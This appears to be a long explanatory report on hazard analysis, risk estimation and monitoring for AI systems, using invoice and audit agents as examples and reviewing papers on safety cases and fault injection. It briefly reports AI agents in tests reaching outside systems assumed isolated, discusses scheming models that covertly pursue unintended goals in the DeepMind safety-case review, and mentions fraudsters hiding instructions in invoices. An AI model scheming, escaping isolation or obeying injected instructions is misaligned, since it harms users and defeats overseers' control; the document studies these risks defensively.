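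The standard was written with military hardware in mind, so applying it to payments is an adaptation. The rating also depends on how people actually work. If the clerk approves every draft without looking, the first version should be rated worse than category 3, whatever the procedure requires. A team should therefore reopen the rating when the clerk's workload doubles, as well as when someone changes the assistant's permissions.

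A spending limit can reduce the index even for an autonomous assistant. The standard treats losses below $100,000 as negligible, so a limit of $50,000 per payment would give an index of 4. But if the assistant misreads a supplier's account number, it will repeat the error on every invoice from that supplier, and forty payments of $50,000 would again lose $2 million. The limit has to apply to the total that can leave the account before somebody notices, and ordinary banking software has to enforce it.

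### What rigour means for a trained model

An index of 1 requires the firm to analyse the assistant's code. In a conventional payment program, that could reveal a line that swaps two account numbers, but a language model's code doesn't show which invoices the model will misread. Khlaaf says that many techniques for building confidence in software, such as static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing, don't carry over to trained models, and that researchers haven't finished developing equivalents. The firm therefore knows from the rating how much rigour it needs, but has no agreed list of steps for achieving that rigour.

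Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a similar gap among the developers of the most capable models. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels resemble the integrity levels that engineers assign to safety functions in other industries. ISO 26262 sets out requirements for car makers at each level, but AI developers have no comparable industry standard from which to derive safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues would like such standards, though they acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels even in conventional software.

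Until such standards exist, the firm can concentrate on controls such as a spending limit, a list of approved payees and a one-day hold. These are ordinary software, so the firm can specify and test them thoroughly. They still need careful analysis, because ordinary software can cause harm even when the model is not at fault. In one of Khlaaf's sample hazards, a calculation error in a self-driving car passes a value that is "not a number" to the speed limit, and the car accelerates uncontrollably.

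The firm can use the rating to decide which permissions to withhold until these safeguards exist, but the rating isn't evidence that the model is reliable enough to have those permissions.

### The case for numbers

The control rating does not account for how often a system makes mistakes. Two assistants with the same permissions receive the same index, even if one misreads a hundred times as many invoices as the other. The firm also cannot use the rating to determine whether a second clerk would prevent more losses than a one-day hold, because that requires estimates of how often mistakes occur.

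Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose estimating the risks of AI systems with a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Analysts trace a chain of events from a feature of the system to a harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a 1975 American study of reactor safety as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure this way. Because AI systems lack a failure history comparable to those industries', Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

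Unlike Khlaaf, who begins her search for hazards with the application, they begin with "aspects" of the system: its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what it can reach and do), and the parts of society it could affect. The team takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level and holds the others fixed. For the invoice assistant, permission to send payments is an affordance, so the team would ask what the present model could do with unrestricted access to the account. They consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. The assistant might pay the wrong supplier by mistake, or it might skilfully carry out instructions that a fraudster had hidden in an invoice.

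This approach covers a wide range of hazards but examines each one less thoroughly. Wisakanto and colleagues defend that choice by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A developer may need this breadth because it can't know every application in advance. But a firm with one invoice assistant may learn more by examining a few payment failures closely.

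Experts usually have to supply the missing numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert gives a best guess and an interval for every quantity, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from cyberattacks without AI, then with it, and represents each scenario as a Bayesian network.

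A much smaller model of the invoice assistant, without the clerk, might look like this. All the figures are invented:

| Quantity | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices a year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that the assistant accepts one | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that the bank's check then misses it | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Fraudulent payments a year | 0.002 | 0.1 | 5 |

The bottom row is the product of the three above it. The best guess is one fraudulent payment in ten years, but the range runs from one in 500 years to five a year. That range combines all the low values at one end and all the high values at the other, which exaggerates the spread if the experts' errors are independent. Even a range a tenth as wide would leave the firm unsure whether it could afford the losses.

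The same model supports a firmer conclusion about the change of permissions. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of the forged invoices that the assistant accepts, whether or not the bank would have caught them. Removing her check then makes fraudulent payments five times as frequent, whatever the correct values in the other rows are. The firm can test the 80% figure by planting forged invoices among the drafts and counting how many she finds. Estimates like these are more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting the losses from either.

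### Scoring the experts

Some methods test the experts before relying on them. In the "classical model" developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, analysts include questions whose answers they know and the experts don't. If an expert gives 90% intervals for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the true answer. If only 10 do, she is almost certainly overconfident, since an expert with accurate intervals would do that badly less than once in 100,000 times. The analysts then give her estimates little or no weight. They also favour narrow intervals, because otherwise an expert could score well by making every interval very wide.

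Sceptics reply that the questions used to score experts have to concern things that have already happened. An expert may know a lot about last year's invoice fraud and still misjudge a kind of attack that nobody has yet attempted. Her score on past events can't show that her estimate for an unprecedented one is calibrated, and waiting to find out would defeat the purpose of estimating the risk in advance. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 accident-free years of operation to support an estimate of one accident in 10,000 years.

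Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, say that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to obtain, and that classical probabilistic assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes beforehand. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision. Jackson and colleagues call the method of Wisakanto and colleagues "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote both papers, so the praise isn't independent.

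Some researchers imitate the Delphi method with language models instead of a human panel. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds, with feedback between rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and showed a positive bias. Panel members that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes.

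Advocates of numerical risk estimates can still reasonably reply to sceptics that any firm letting its assistant send payments has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it writes down a figure. If it does write one down, others can see which step the figure depends on and test that step. For example, anyone with access to the assistant can measure how often it accepts a forged invoice, even though nobody can observe a once-in-10,000-years accident on demand. The main weakness of such a risk model is that it omits any chain of events the experts failed to imagine.

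### How frontier developers judge risk

In mature industries, regulators often state acceptable risk as a frequency. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. They find that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model reaches a certain level in tests of, say, cyberattack skills, the developer adds safeguards.

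A capability threshold doesn't measure how likely or how severe harm would be, and it can miss a change in permissions. The invoice assistant needs the same ability to read an invoice whether it drafts the payment or sends it, so a test of that ability would give the same result for both versions. Ziosi and colleagues say that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and cover access and deployment less systematically.

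Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as a world without the model, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a company accepts any release no more than 10% riskier than the one before. After ten such releases, the risk could be 2.6 times as high, although each increase was small. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem, which a fixed baseline would avoid.

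Feakins and colleagues criticise the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier models because the analysis is mostly qualitative and is used after development to argue that the model is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test finished aircraft, but they base their case for safety on decisions made throughout the design. A frontier safety case would be more like theirs if developers explained in it, for example, which hazardous material they had removed from the training data and why.

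They think developers are well placed to keep hazard logs, because they already publish evaluations, blog posts and system cards (reports that accompany new models). But a reader often can't use these documents to trace a hazard from its discovery to a safeguard and an owner. Ziosi and colleagues say a risk register should also document the scope, the assumptions, the methods used to find each risk and every later change. With these records, an outsider could check whether the analysts had considered a new permission or had not revisited the old entry.

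The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling systemic risks, but Jackson and colleagues report that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts haven't agreed on what they are.

### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving outsiders an unusual chance to examine such an argument in detail. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understood its own circumstances, an ability called situational awareness. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini lacked both abilities.

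In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the argument with six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its logic, worked out their own routes to severe harm and looked for evidence against each claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it doesn't limit which risks they consider.

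They praised the clear structure of the case and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests. But much of what they would expect in a hazard analysis was missing from the published material:

| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| The decision the case supports | Unclear whether it informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only research |
| A definition of severe harm | None in the case, so they wrote their own |
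| A description of the system | Unclear whether "the model" included tools, memory and safeguards |
| The conditions of use | "Internal deployment", which might mean a few teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| Hazard and risk analyses | None available to them |
| A justification for how rigorous the case should be | None |

Khlaaf warned about the gaps in the middle of the table. A model that answers questions for a small research team and a model that can change Android's code present different hazards, even if their test results are identical. Assumptions about a model's surroundings matter too. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems although their developers had assumed the agents were isolated, so that assumption needed monitoring.

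The reviewers also doubted that the case covered every relevant route to harm. DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse, misalignment and AI research capabilities as separate categories, which leaves out combinations such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. Ordinary mistakes could also cause severe harm without any stealth. Barrett and colleagues cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a bad software deployment in 2012 that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

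These examples weaken the claim that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm, which the reviewers defined as a loss above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike incident is the stronger example because it meets that definition, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned a model that causes harm deliberately. But they show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls, and a scheming model might exploit the same weakness.

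The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the abilities those tasks tested once deployed. They considered rating the strength of the evidence in numbers but used words instead, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

The review also has limits. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so they can't say which analyses exist internally. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a sensible way to counter a developer's optimism but may make the gaps look larger than they are. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have intended it only as research.

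The safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are actively trying to improve some of them, such as situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that every safety case, even a flawless one, state how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would end its validity. Their review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. For a review to influence a release, the developer would have to share the system description and hazard analyses with outsiders while still building the model.

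## An audit agent: sorting failures found in operation

Auditors look for debts that a company owed at year-end but left out of its books. They compare later payments with invoices, purchase orders and delivery records. An AI agent can do some of this work while software monitors check for failures. The monitors may produce thousands of findings, so the audit firm needs a rule for deciding which ones to send to a person.

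Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, based such a rule on FMEA. Teams usually use FMEA during design to rate the failures they expect, but Boston and colleagues used it to assign severity levels to what the monitors found in operation.

### An unfinished agent and 100 planted errors

The researchers generated a bundle of ten documents for each of 120 fictional manufacturing companies. The agent processed a clean version of every bundle and, for 100 of the companies, also a version with one planted error, for a total of 220 runs. The planted errors were of five types: a wrong total, a wrong unit price, a mismatched quantity, mismatched supplier details and dates out of sequence. Each type had four levels of difficulty, with five bundles for each combination of type and level.

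The agent was an early version with two known defects. Its first stage identified each document's type but did not send this to the next stage, which therefore read every document as an invoice. A later stage was supposed to compare documents with one another but received nothing to compare and reported "pass" every time. The agent reported no errors in any document.

Boston and colleagues chose this agent because they believe many firms start using agents before all the parts are properly connected. They say this matches what they have seen in practice, but they report no data from real deployments.

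### Monitors at three scopes

Some monitors looked for problems within a single run, others compared runs, and a structural monitor checked whether the agent had processed every document it was supposed to receive.

| Scope | Example of a check | Total findings | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Do the extracted values have support in the document? | 10,136 | 0.02 |
| Across runs | Did this run extract much less than other runs? | 97 | 1.25 |
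| Structure | Does the number of documents processed match the number expected? | 220 | 0.00 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The main within-run monitor produced 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of 1.0, so its coefficient is 1.0 / 45.7, or 0.02. Boston and colleagues take a value near zero as a sign of a defect that affects every run alike, and a high value as a sign of effects that vary between runs. They also argue that the coefficient distinguishes the three scopes without requiring known correct answers.

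The second claim is doubtful, because the coefficient depends heavily on how often a monitor fires. If a monitor raises one finding in a share p of runs and none in the rest, its coefficient is

√((1 − p) / p)

The cross-run monitors fired in 41% of runs, so this formula gives a coefficient of 1.20, close to the reported 1.25. Two other within-run monitors, not included in the 0.02 figure, fired in only 59 and 9 of the 220 runs. Their coefficients, calculated from the published counts, would be about 1.7 and at least 4.8, both higher than the cross-run figure. A high coefficient may therefore mean only that a finding is rare.

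The standard a monitor uses matters more here, because a monitor that compares each run with the average of the others can't detect a defect that makes every run equally bad. Fixed rules, such as a comparison of two document counts, revealed both of the constant problems in this study.

### Four severity levels

The researchers adapted four severity levels from the military standard discussed for the invoice assistant:

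| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | The whole process is unreliable | Stop automatic processing and alert someone at once |
| 2. Critical | Results are materially wrong, or the agent misses something significant | A person reviews the finding before anyone relies on the result |
| 3. Marginal | Results are worse but usable | Staff check samples periodically |
| 4. Negligible | There is little effect | Software handles it, or staff postpone it |

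The rule sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical findings to people, which reduced the number for human review by a factor of 43. No finding received level 1 or 4, because the researchers had preset every monitor to level 2 or 3. The software therefore did not assess how serious each individual finding was.

Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from a fault in the test environment. A Mac had added hidden files to the folders, so the structural monitor's expected count was 20 documents when there were only 10. The agent had processed all 10. Boston and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and calculate that the reduction would be 445-fold without these findings. But elsewhere they still describe the mismatch as a gap in the agent's integration.

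The other 23 critical findings came from runs that the monitor flagged for extracting unusually little information, meaning more than two standard deviations below the average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 5 of the 220 runs would fall that low through ordinary variation. The study doesn't report whether anyone investigated the 23 runs and found a problem.

More worrying, the invoice defect produced 10,057 findings that nobody had to read because they were all rated marginal. They received this rating even though the agent missed all 100 planted errors and the definition of "critical" includes missing something significant. Someone who read only the critical findings would have seen 220 about hidden files and none about the misread documents. Periodically sampling the marginal findings would probably have revealed the defect, but no human reviewed them in the experiment.

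A firm could avoid this by grouping identical findings and sending a person one copy with the number of occurrences. It could also require human review of anything that occurs in every run. The researchers' full method considers severity, probability and exposure, but they used only severity here because they thought the other two required information from real deployment. Yet they already knew that the invoice defect had affected all 220 runs.

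In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a language model instead reads the record of a run and scores the severity of each error separately, from 0 to 10. This method could treat a $5 discrepancy differently from a $5 million one, though the scores would need checking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes a table of agent failures with severity ratings that it describes as illustrative and not empirically validated. The same caution applies to the audit study, which set its own levels and tested them on one agent with synthetic documents.

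Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, which sells services for managing generative AI, according to Built In's *Reins AI*. They recommend early monitoring and have a commercial reason to do so, but they also published a result that contradicted their hypothesis.

### Why the planted errors left no trace

Across the 100 pairs, Boston and colleagues could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones by how the monitors' findings varied, although they had expected a difference. An agent that reads a delivery record as an invoice produces the same unsupported values whether or not the quantity on the record is wrong.

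A structural defect can hide a failure that the hazard analysis predicted. Suppose a team has listed "the agent overlooks a wrong quantity" as a hazard cause, with the comparison stage as the safeguard. A month without an alarm could mean that such errors are rare, or that the comparison stage received no documents. The team can't tell which from the lack of alarms alone.

A bundle with a planted error typically produced about 46 findings, and its clean counterpart produced about as many. Without the clean runs, the findings might have looked like evidence that the monitors had detected something.

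Boston and colleagues expect complete masking only when a defect affects every document in the same way. A defect that cuts off long documents would hide errors only in those documents. Suppose 80% of documents are short, and the agent catches 90% of the errors in them but none in the long ones. If errors are equally common in both, it catches 72% of all errors. A team that saw only this average might try to improve the model when the problem was the length limit.

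### Error injection

In error injection, also called fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a failure to see whether the safeguard detects it. The planted wrong doses and forged invoices in earlier examples work this way. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, explains that many faults are too rare or unsafe to wait for in a live system. Engineers can also inject faults into a simulation to see what effects the failure modes in an FMEA would have, as *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025) describes for electric bicycles.

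To test the comparison stage, a team could change one price in a bundle and write down in advance which alarm should appear. It would run the agent on the original and altered bundles, confirm that the altered price had reached the comparison stage, and check that the alarm appeared only for the altered bundle. If the alarm did not appear for that bundle, the stated safeguard would have failed for this error.

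The same approach can test the monitors. In the audit study, one efficiency monitor flagged values more than three standard deviations above the average for the run. With ten documents, no value can be that far from the average. If nine documents take the same time and the tenth takes much longer, the tenth is

9 / √10 ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the average, however slow it is. If the monitor compared the ten documents in each run, as the paper describes, it could never have fired. The published totals contain no findings from it. A team could have discovered this by making one document take an hour.

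Confirming that a planted fault had an effect can be difficult. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten types of fault in five systems of cooperating agents, producing 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones. One fault delayed a message between agents by about 15 seconds. Runs with this delay took between 3 seconds less and 26 seconds more than the matching clean runs, because the agents' ordinary work varied so much.

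Zhang and colleagues then removed the labels and asked language models to identify each fault from the record of the run. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing. The models almost never recognised a bypassed guardrail, where a check approves a request it should block. The record then shows "pass", much as it did for the audit agent's comparison stage. Giving the models a clean run for comparison helped with some faults but not this one. These models had no special training for the task, so other tools may do better. Still, a team that wants to know whether a guardrail works should send it a forbidden request instead of relying on its log.

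Faults that produce no error message seem harder for agents too. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the responses agents received from their tools. On average, the agents passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but fewer than half of those in which it returned poor-quality data.

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared known faults in AI services with the faults that ready-made injection tools could simulate. None of the tools examined covered defective code or wrong configuration, the category that includes the audit agent's fixed invoice format. A team can still create such a defect by hand. For instance, it can disconnect the comparison stage from its documents and check that the agent refuses to report "pass".

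The main limit of error injection is that it tests only failures somebody has thought of. *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) warns that even many random simulations can't guarantee that they include every relevant fault, and that injection does not replace FMEA or fault trees. General rules can help with failures nobody imagined. No one had planted the Mac's hidden files, but the monitor found them through the rule that the number of documents going in should equal the number processed.

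The share of planted errors that a safeguard catches does not show how often real errors occur. Pan and colleagues say that findings from faults constructed by researchers need confirmation in the field before they can be used to estimate failure rates.

### An FMEA table for agents

Pan and colleagues offer a starting list of failures to plant and monitor. Their AI-FMEA table contains twelve failure modes, with typical causes, warning signals and controls. It assigns them to four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Three of the rows fit the audit agent, although the last column is an application of their table and not part of it:

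| Failure mode | Warning signals | Controls | Audit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generation | Missing citations; contradictions with the source | Checks on where information came from | Extracted values have no support in the document |
| Information loss between agents | Important facts disappear when work is handed over | Structured handovers that include source text | The document type does not reach the next stage |
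| Tool or environment failure | More tool errors; longer runs | Health monitoring; automatic cut-offs | Hidden files double the expected number of documents |

The table doesn't rate severity or likelihood, so it avoids the arbitrary multiplication of a risk priority number, but a team can't use it to decide what to fix first. Boston and colleagues provide severity levels but don't list causes and controls for each finding. A firm could combine the two by choosing the relevant rows of the table and rating their severity for its own audits.

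Several of the warning signals depend on change, such as a rise in tool errors or a drift in the inputs, so they would not reveal a defect present since the first run. For each row that relies on such a signal, the firm should add a fixed rule or a planted error before the agent starts work.

The table is also only a starting point. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes, including outputs that have the right format but break a business rule. For example, an audit agent might extract a payment date correctly but assign the debt to the wrong year, which a check on the extracted values would not catch.

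### From a finding to the hazard log

A monitoring finding of any severity should reopen an entry in the hazard log if it contradicts an assumption or shows that a safeguard does not work. The safety performance indicators for robotaxis serve the same purpose. If the finding fits no existing entry, the team should write a new entry.

For the audit agent, an invented entry might change like this:

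| Field | Before the finding | After the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An auditor relies on a "pass" although the agent has missed a mismatch | Unchanged |
| Possible loss | Investors lose money because the accounts omit a debt | Unchanged |
| Causes | The model overlooks a difference between documents | Add: the comparison stage receives no documents; the agent reads every document as an invoice |
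| Safeguard | The comparison stage | Auditors compare the documents by hand until the repair passes its tests |
| Assumption to watch | Every document reaches the comparison stage with its correct type | False in all 220 runs; add an alarm for missing documents or types |
| Condition for closing | None | The agent catches planted errors and raises no alarm on their clean counterparts |
| Owner | Head of audit software | Unchanged, with a deadline |

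In health care, Pavard's *Clinical Safety Fundamentals* describes the safety incident log as evidence of whether the hazard log represents the system's risks. This works only if someone compares the two logs. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* makes health organisations responsible for assessing the effects of a developer's updates, so a repair needs its own review.

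Pan and colleagues recommend a loop of failure reporting, analysis and corrective action, in which engineers treat each change as a repair and compare failures before and after it. Boston and colleagues predict that repairing the invoice defect would reduce the main monitor's findings from 45.7 per run to nearly zero. Such a drop would show that the agent had stopped reading every document as an invoice, but not that it could find errors, because the comparison stage might still be receiving no documents.

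The firm should therefore run the same 100 pairs again after repairing both defects. If the agent then catches 24 of the 25 easy errors but only 8 of the 25 hardest ones, the firm could let it screen for large discrepancies while auditors continue to check for small ones. The hazard log should record that division of work as a new assumption.

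## Testing the methods: predicted errors against observed errors

The audit firm could rerun the planted errors to find out whether its repair had worked, but that would not show whether its hazard analysis had listed the right problems. To test the analysis, someone has to write down the predicted problems, record those that occur in use and compare the two lists. Chambers did not do this for the factory vehicle, nor did Rismani and colleagues for the sepsis alarm. Specialists in ergonomics, the study of how people use equipment, have made such comparisons for simpler machines and for airliner cockpits.

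### Agreement and accuracy

A method is reliable if it gives much the same results each time. Researchers test this by giving the same system to several analysts (inter-rater reliability) or to one analyst twice, some weeks apart (intra-rater reliability). A method is valid if the problems it predicts are the ones that occur.

Reliable methods can still be invalid. If five analysts all leave the night nurse out of their diagrams of a ward, they will agree with one another but miss her mistakes. Low reliability still limits how far a firm can trust a single analysis, because another analyst might have produced a different list of predicted errors.

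*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) shows how much one person's results can vary. Thirty safety practitioners used three methods to analyse a fatal 2018 collision between an automated Uber vehicle and a pedestrian in Arizona, then repeated the exercise four weeks later. The researchers supplied the contributory factors, so participants only had to sort and connect them. In AcciMap, one of the three methods, analysts place each factor on a level of the system and draw arrows between factors. On average, participants put 76% of the factors on the same level both times, but only 36% of the arrows in their second diagram had appeared in their first. When the researchers compared ten of the practitioners with one another, agreement on arrows was typically 27%.

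Drawing a fault tree or an STPA control diagram requires similar judgements about what affects what. The study did not test those two methods, but its results are a reason to ask a second person to draw the diagram independently.

### Scoring a list of predictions

To measure validity, researchers borrow a scheme from signal detection theory and sort every candidate error into one of four groups:

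| | Error observed | Error not observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | Hit (H) | False alarm (FA) |
| **Not predicted** | Miss (M) | Correct rejection (CR) |

Suppose there are 40 candidate errors for a machine, and nine of them occur. An analyst predicts 12 errors, including six of the nine that occur. She has six hits, three misses, six false alarms and 25 correct rejections, so she has judged 31 of the 40 candidates correctly. But someone who predicted no errors would also be right about 31 of them, so researchers don't simply count correct judgements.

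The sensitivity index averages the share of real errors that the analyst found and the share of the other candidates that she left out:

S = ½ × [H / (H + M) + 1 − FA / (FA + CR)]

S = ½ × [6/9 + 1 − 6/31] ≈ 0.74

An analyst who predicts no errors scores 0.5, as does one who predicts every possible error. A score of 0.74 is therefore only about halfway between useless and a perfect score of 1.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the same four counts:

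MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

MCC = (6 × 25 − 6 × 3) / √(12 × 9 × 31 × 28) ≈ 0.43

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* treats 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. The MCC also reflects that only half of the analyst's predictions came true, whereas the sensitivity index compares her six false alarms only with the 31 possible errors that did not occur.

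Both scores depend on how many candidate errors the researchers consider. If they add 960 far-fetched errors that nobody predicts and that never happen, the analyst's sensitivity rises to 0.83 and her MCC to 0.57, although her predictions have not changed. Researchers can compare scores fairly only if the analysts worked from the same candidate errors.

### Buying a chocolate bar

Stanton and Baber tested two methods on a confectionery vending machine: SHERPA, the step-by-step method applied earlier to the AI scribe, and their own Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI). An analyst using TAFEI lists the machine's states, such as waiting for coins or waiting for a selection, and checks every possible move between them. Any move the machine allows that does not help the buyer is a potential error.

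Three groups of 36 students predicted the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar with a 50p coin. Everyone attended a two-hour session on human error. The SHERPA and TAFEI groups each had another hour of training in their method and received a ready-made task analysis. The third group relied on its own judgement. For comparison, the researchers watched 75 purchases without the buyers' knowledge and saw nine types of error, such as pressing the wrong number or leaving the change behind.

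Stanton and Baber, in *Validating TAFEI*, give these averages for two of the groups:

| Group | Hits, out of nine | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 2.8 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| TAFEI | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The difference in hits is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms could easily be. Even with TAFEI, the students missed more than half of the errors. The SHERPA group had more hits than the TAFEI group, but also more false alarms.

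The extra false alarms could be a considerable burden. In an earlier study of SHERPA by Stanton and Stevenage, novices averaged 15.4 false alarms, or about 20% of the errors that did not occur. They scored between 0.73 and 0.76 on the sensitivity index, which implies that they found roughly two thirds of the real errors. The TAFEI group also scored 0.73, so the two methods are about equal on this index. They differ more on the MCC, which is about 0.55 for TAFEI and 0.33 for SHERPA when calculated from the averages.

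Stanton and Baber attribute the difference to how the methods work. SHERPA offers up to ten possible errors for each action, and novices would rather keep a doubtful one than risk missing something. With TAFEI, they consider only moves between the machine's states. But TAFEI suits devices that people use one step at a time, with a clear boundary between user and machine. An analyst could list a vending machine's states in an afternoon, but not those of a chatbot that accepts any sentence. For AI systems, analysts may therefore have to accept more false alarms to have a method they can apply at all.

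The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of SHERPA and TAFEI. The two trained groups received an extra hour of teaching and a chart of the task, and either could have helped them without the methods. A fairer control group would have had the same chart and an extra hour to think about it.

In the second experiment, the TAFEI group repeated the exercise twice, at weekly intervals:

| Attempt | Hits, out of nine | False alarms | Sensitivity |
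|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Second | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| Third | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0.79 |

The students improved once and then levelled off. But they worked on the same machine each time and could see the observed errors after each attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from memory. More surprisingly, they still missed an average of 3.6 of the nine errors. In a parallel experiment, 25 students used SHERPA three times and reached a similar sensitivity.

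To measure reliability, Stanton and Baber correlated students' sensitivity scores across occasions. For TAFEI, the correlation was 0.46 between the first two attempts and 0.67 between the last two. These correlations measure whether the same students did well each time, not whether they predicted the same errors. A student could replace half of her correct predictions with different ones and keep the same score.

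Experts did better in an earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground. An expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, 9 of which occurred. An expert using TAFEI predicted 10, all of which occurred. But the study had only two analysts, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from their skill and how much from the methods.

### When new errors stop appearing

In the ticket-machine study, Stanton and Baber considered 75 purchases enough because, in more than 300 transactions, 90% of the error types had appeared within the first 20 and no new type appeared after the 75th.

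Such an early plateau is possible only if most of the error types are common. An error that occurs with probability r in each transaction will appear at least once in the first 20 with probability

1 − (1 − r)²⁰

Within 20 transactions, the researchers have an 88% chance of seeing a mistake that people make once in ten transactions. The chance is 18% for a mistake made once in a hundred transactions and 0.2% for one made once in 10,000.

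An AI scribe has to deal with anything a patient or doctor might say, whereas a ticket machine has a few buttons and does one job. Many of the scribe's error types may therefore each be rare, and new ones could keep appearing after thousands of consultations. Its developer may update the model before new types stop appearing. The count has to start again after an update, or if the scribe moves from general practice to an emergency department.

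Rare errors may also remain undiscovered after a plateau. By the rule of three, after at least 225 transactions without a new error type, the chance of a new type in the next one could still be about 1.3%. That would matter little at a ticket machine, but a great deal in an AI service that handles a million tasks a day.

A team can plot the number of error types it has found against the number of tasks it has checked. If the curve is still rising, the list is incomplete. If the curve is flat, the team has probably found the common errors, but only for the conditions in which it collected the data.

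### Pilots and the wrong knob

Observed errors are harder to collect for a more dangerous task. Aircraft accidents are rare, and the reports seldom contain enough detail about how pilots handled the controls. In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues therefore asked pilots which errors they had made, or knew a colleague had made, during an automatic landing in one type of airliner. Forty-six pilots from three British airlines reported 57 types of error. Of these pilots, 78% had turned the heading knob when they meant to adjust the speed, and 20% had forgotten to lower the landing gear until someone reminded them.

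Eight engineering graduates, who were not experts in aviation or human factors, used SHERPA to predict the errors. Their average sensitivity was 0.68 at the first attempt and 0.71 four weeks later. One analyst's hits rose from 62 to 98 between the two attempts, and false alarms rose from 76 to 116. The analyst seems to have become more willing to call an error credible, rather than better at judging which errors were. Harris and colleagues consider more false alarms acceptable in a safety-critical industry if they come with more hits.

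When the researchers pooled the eight analyses, they counted 52 hits, five misses and four false alarms, a sensitivity of about 0.9. These figures do not show how much pooling helped, because they are not comparable with the individual ones. Each analyst had between 27 and 116 false alarms, so a pool of all their predictions could not contain just four. The individual scores are also based on about 104 observed errors instead of 57. The researchers must have grouped or filtered the predictions before pooling them, and the paper does not explain how.

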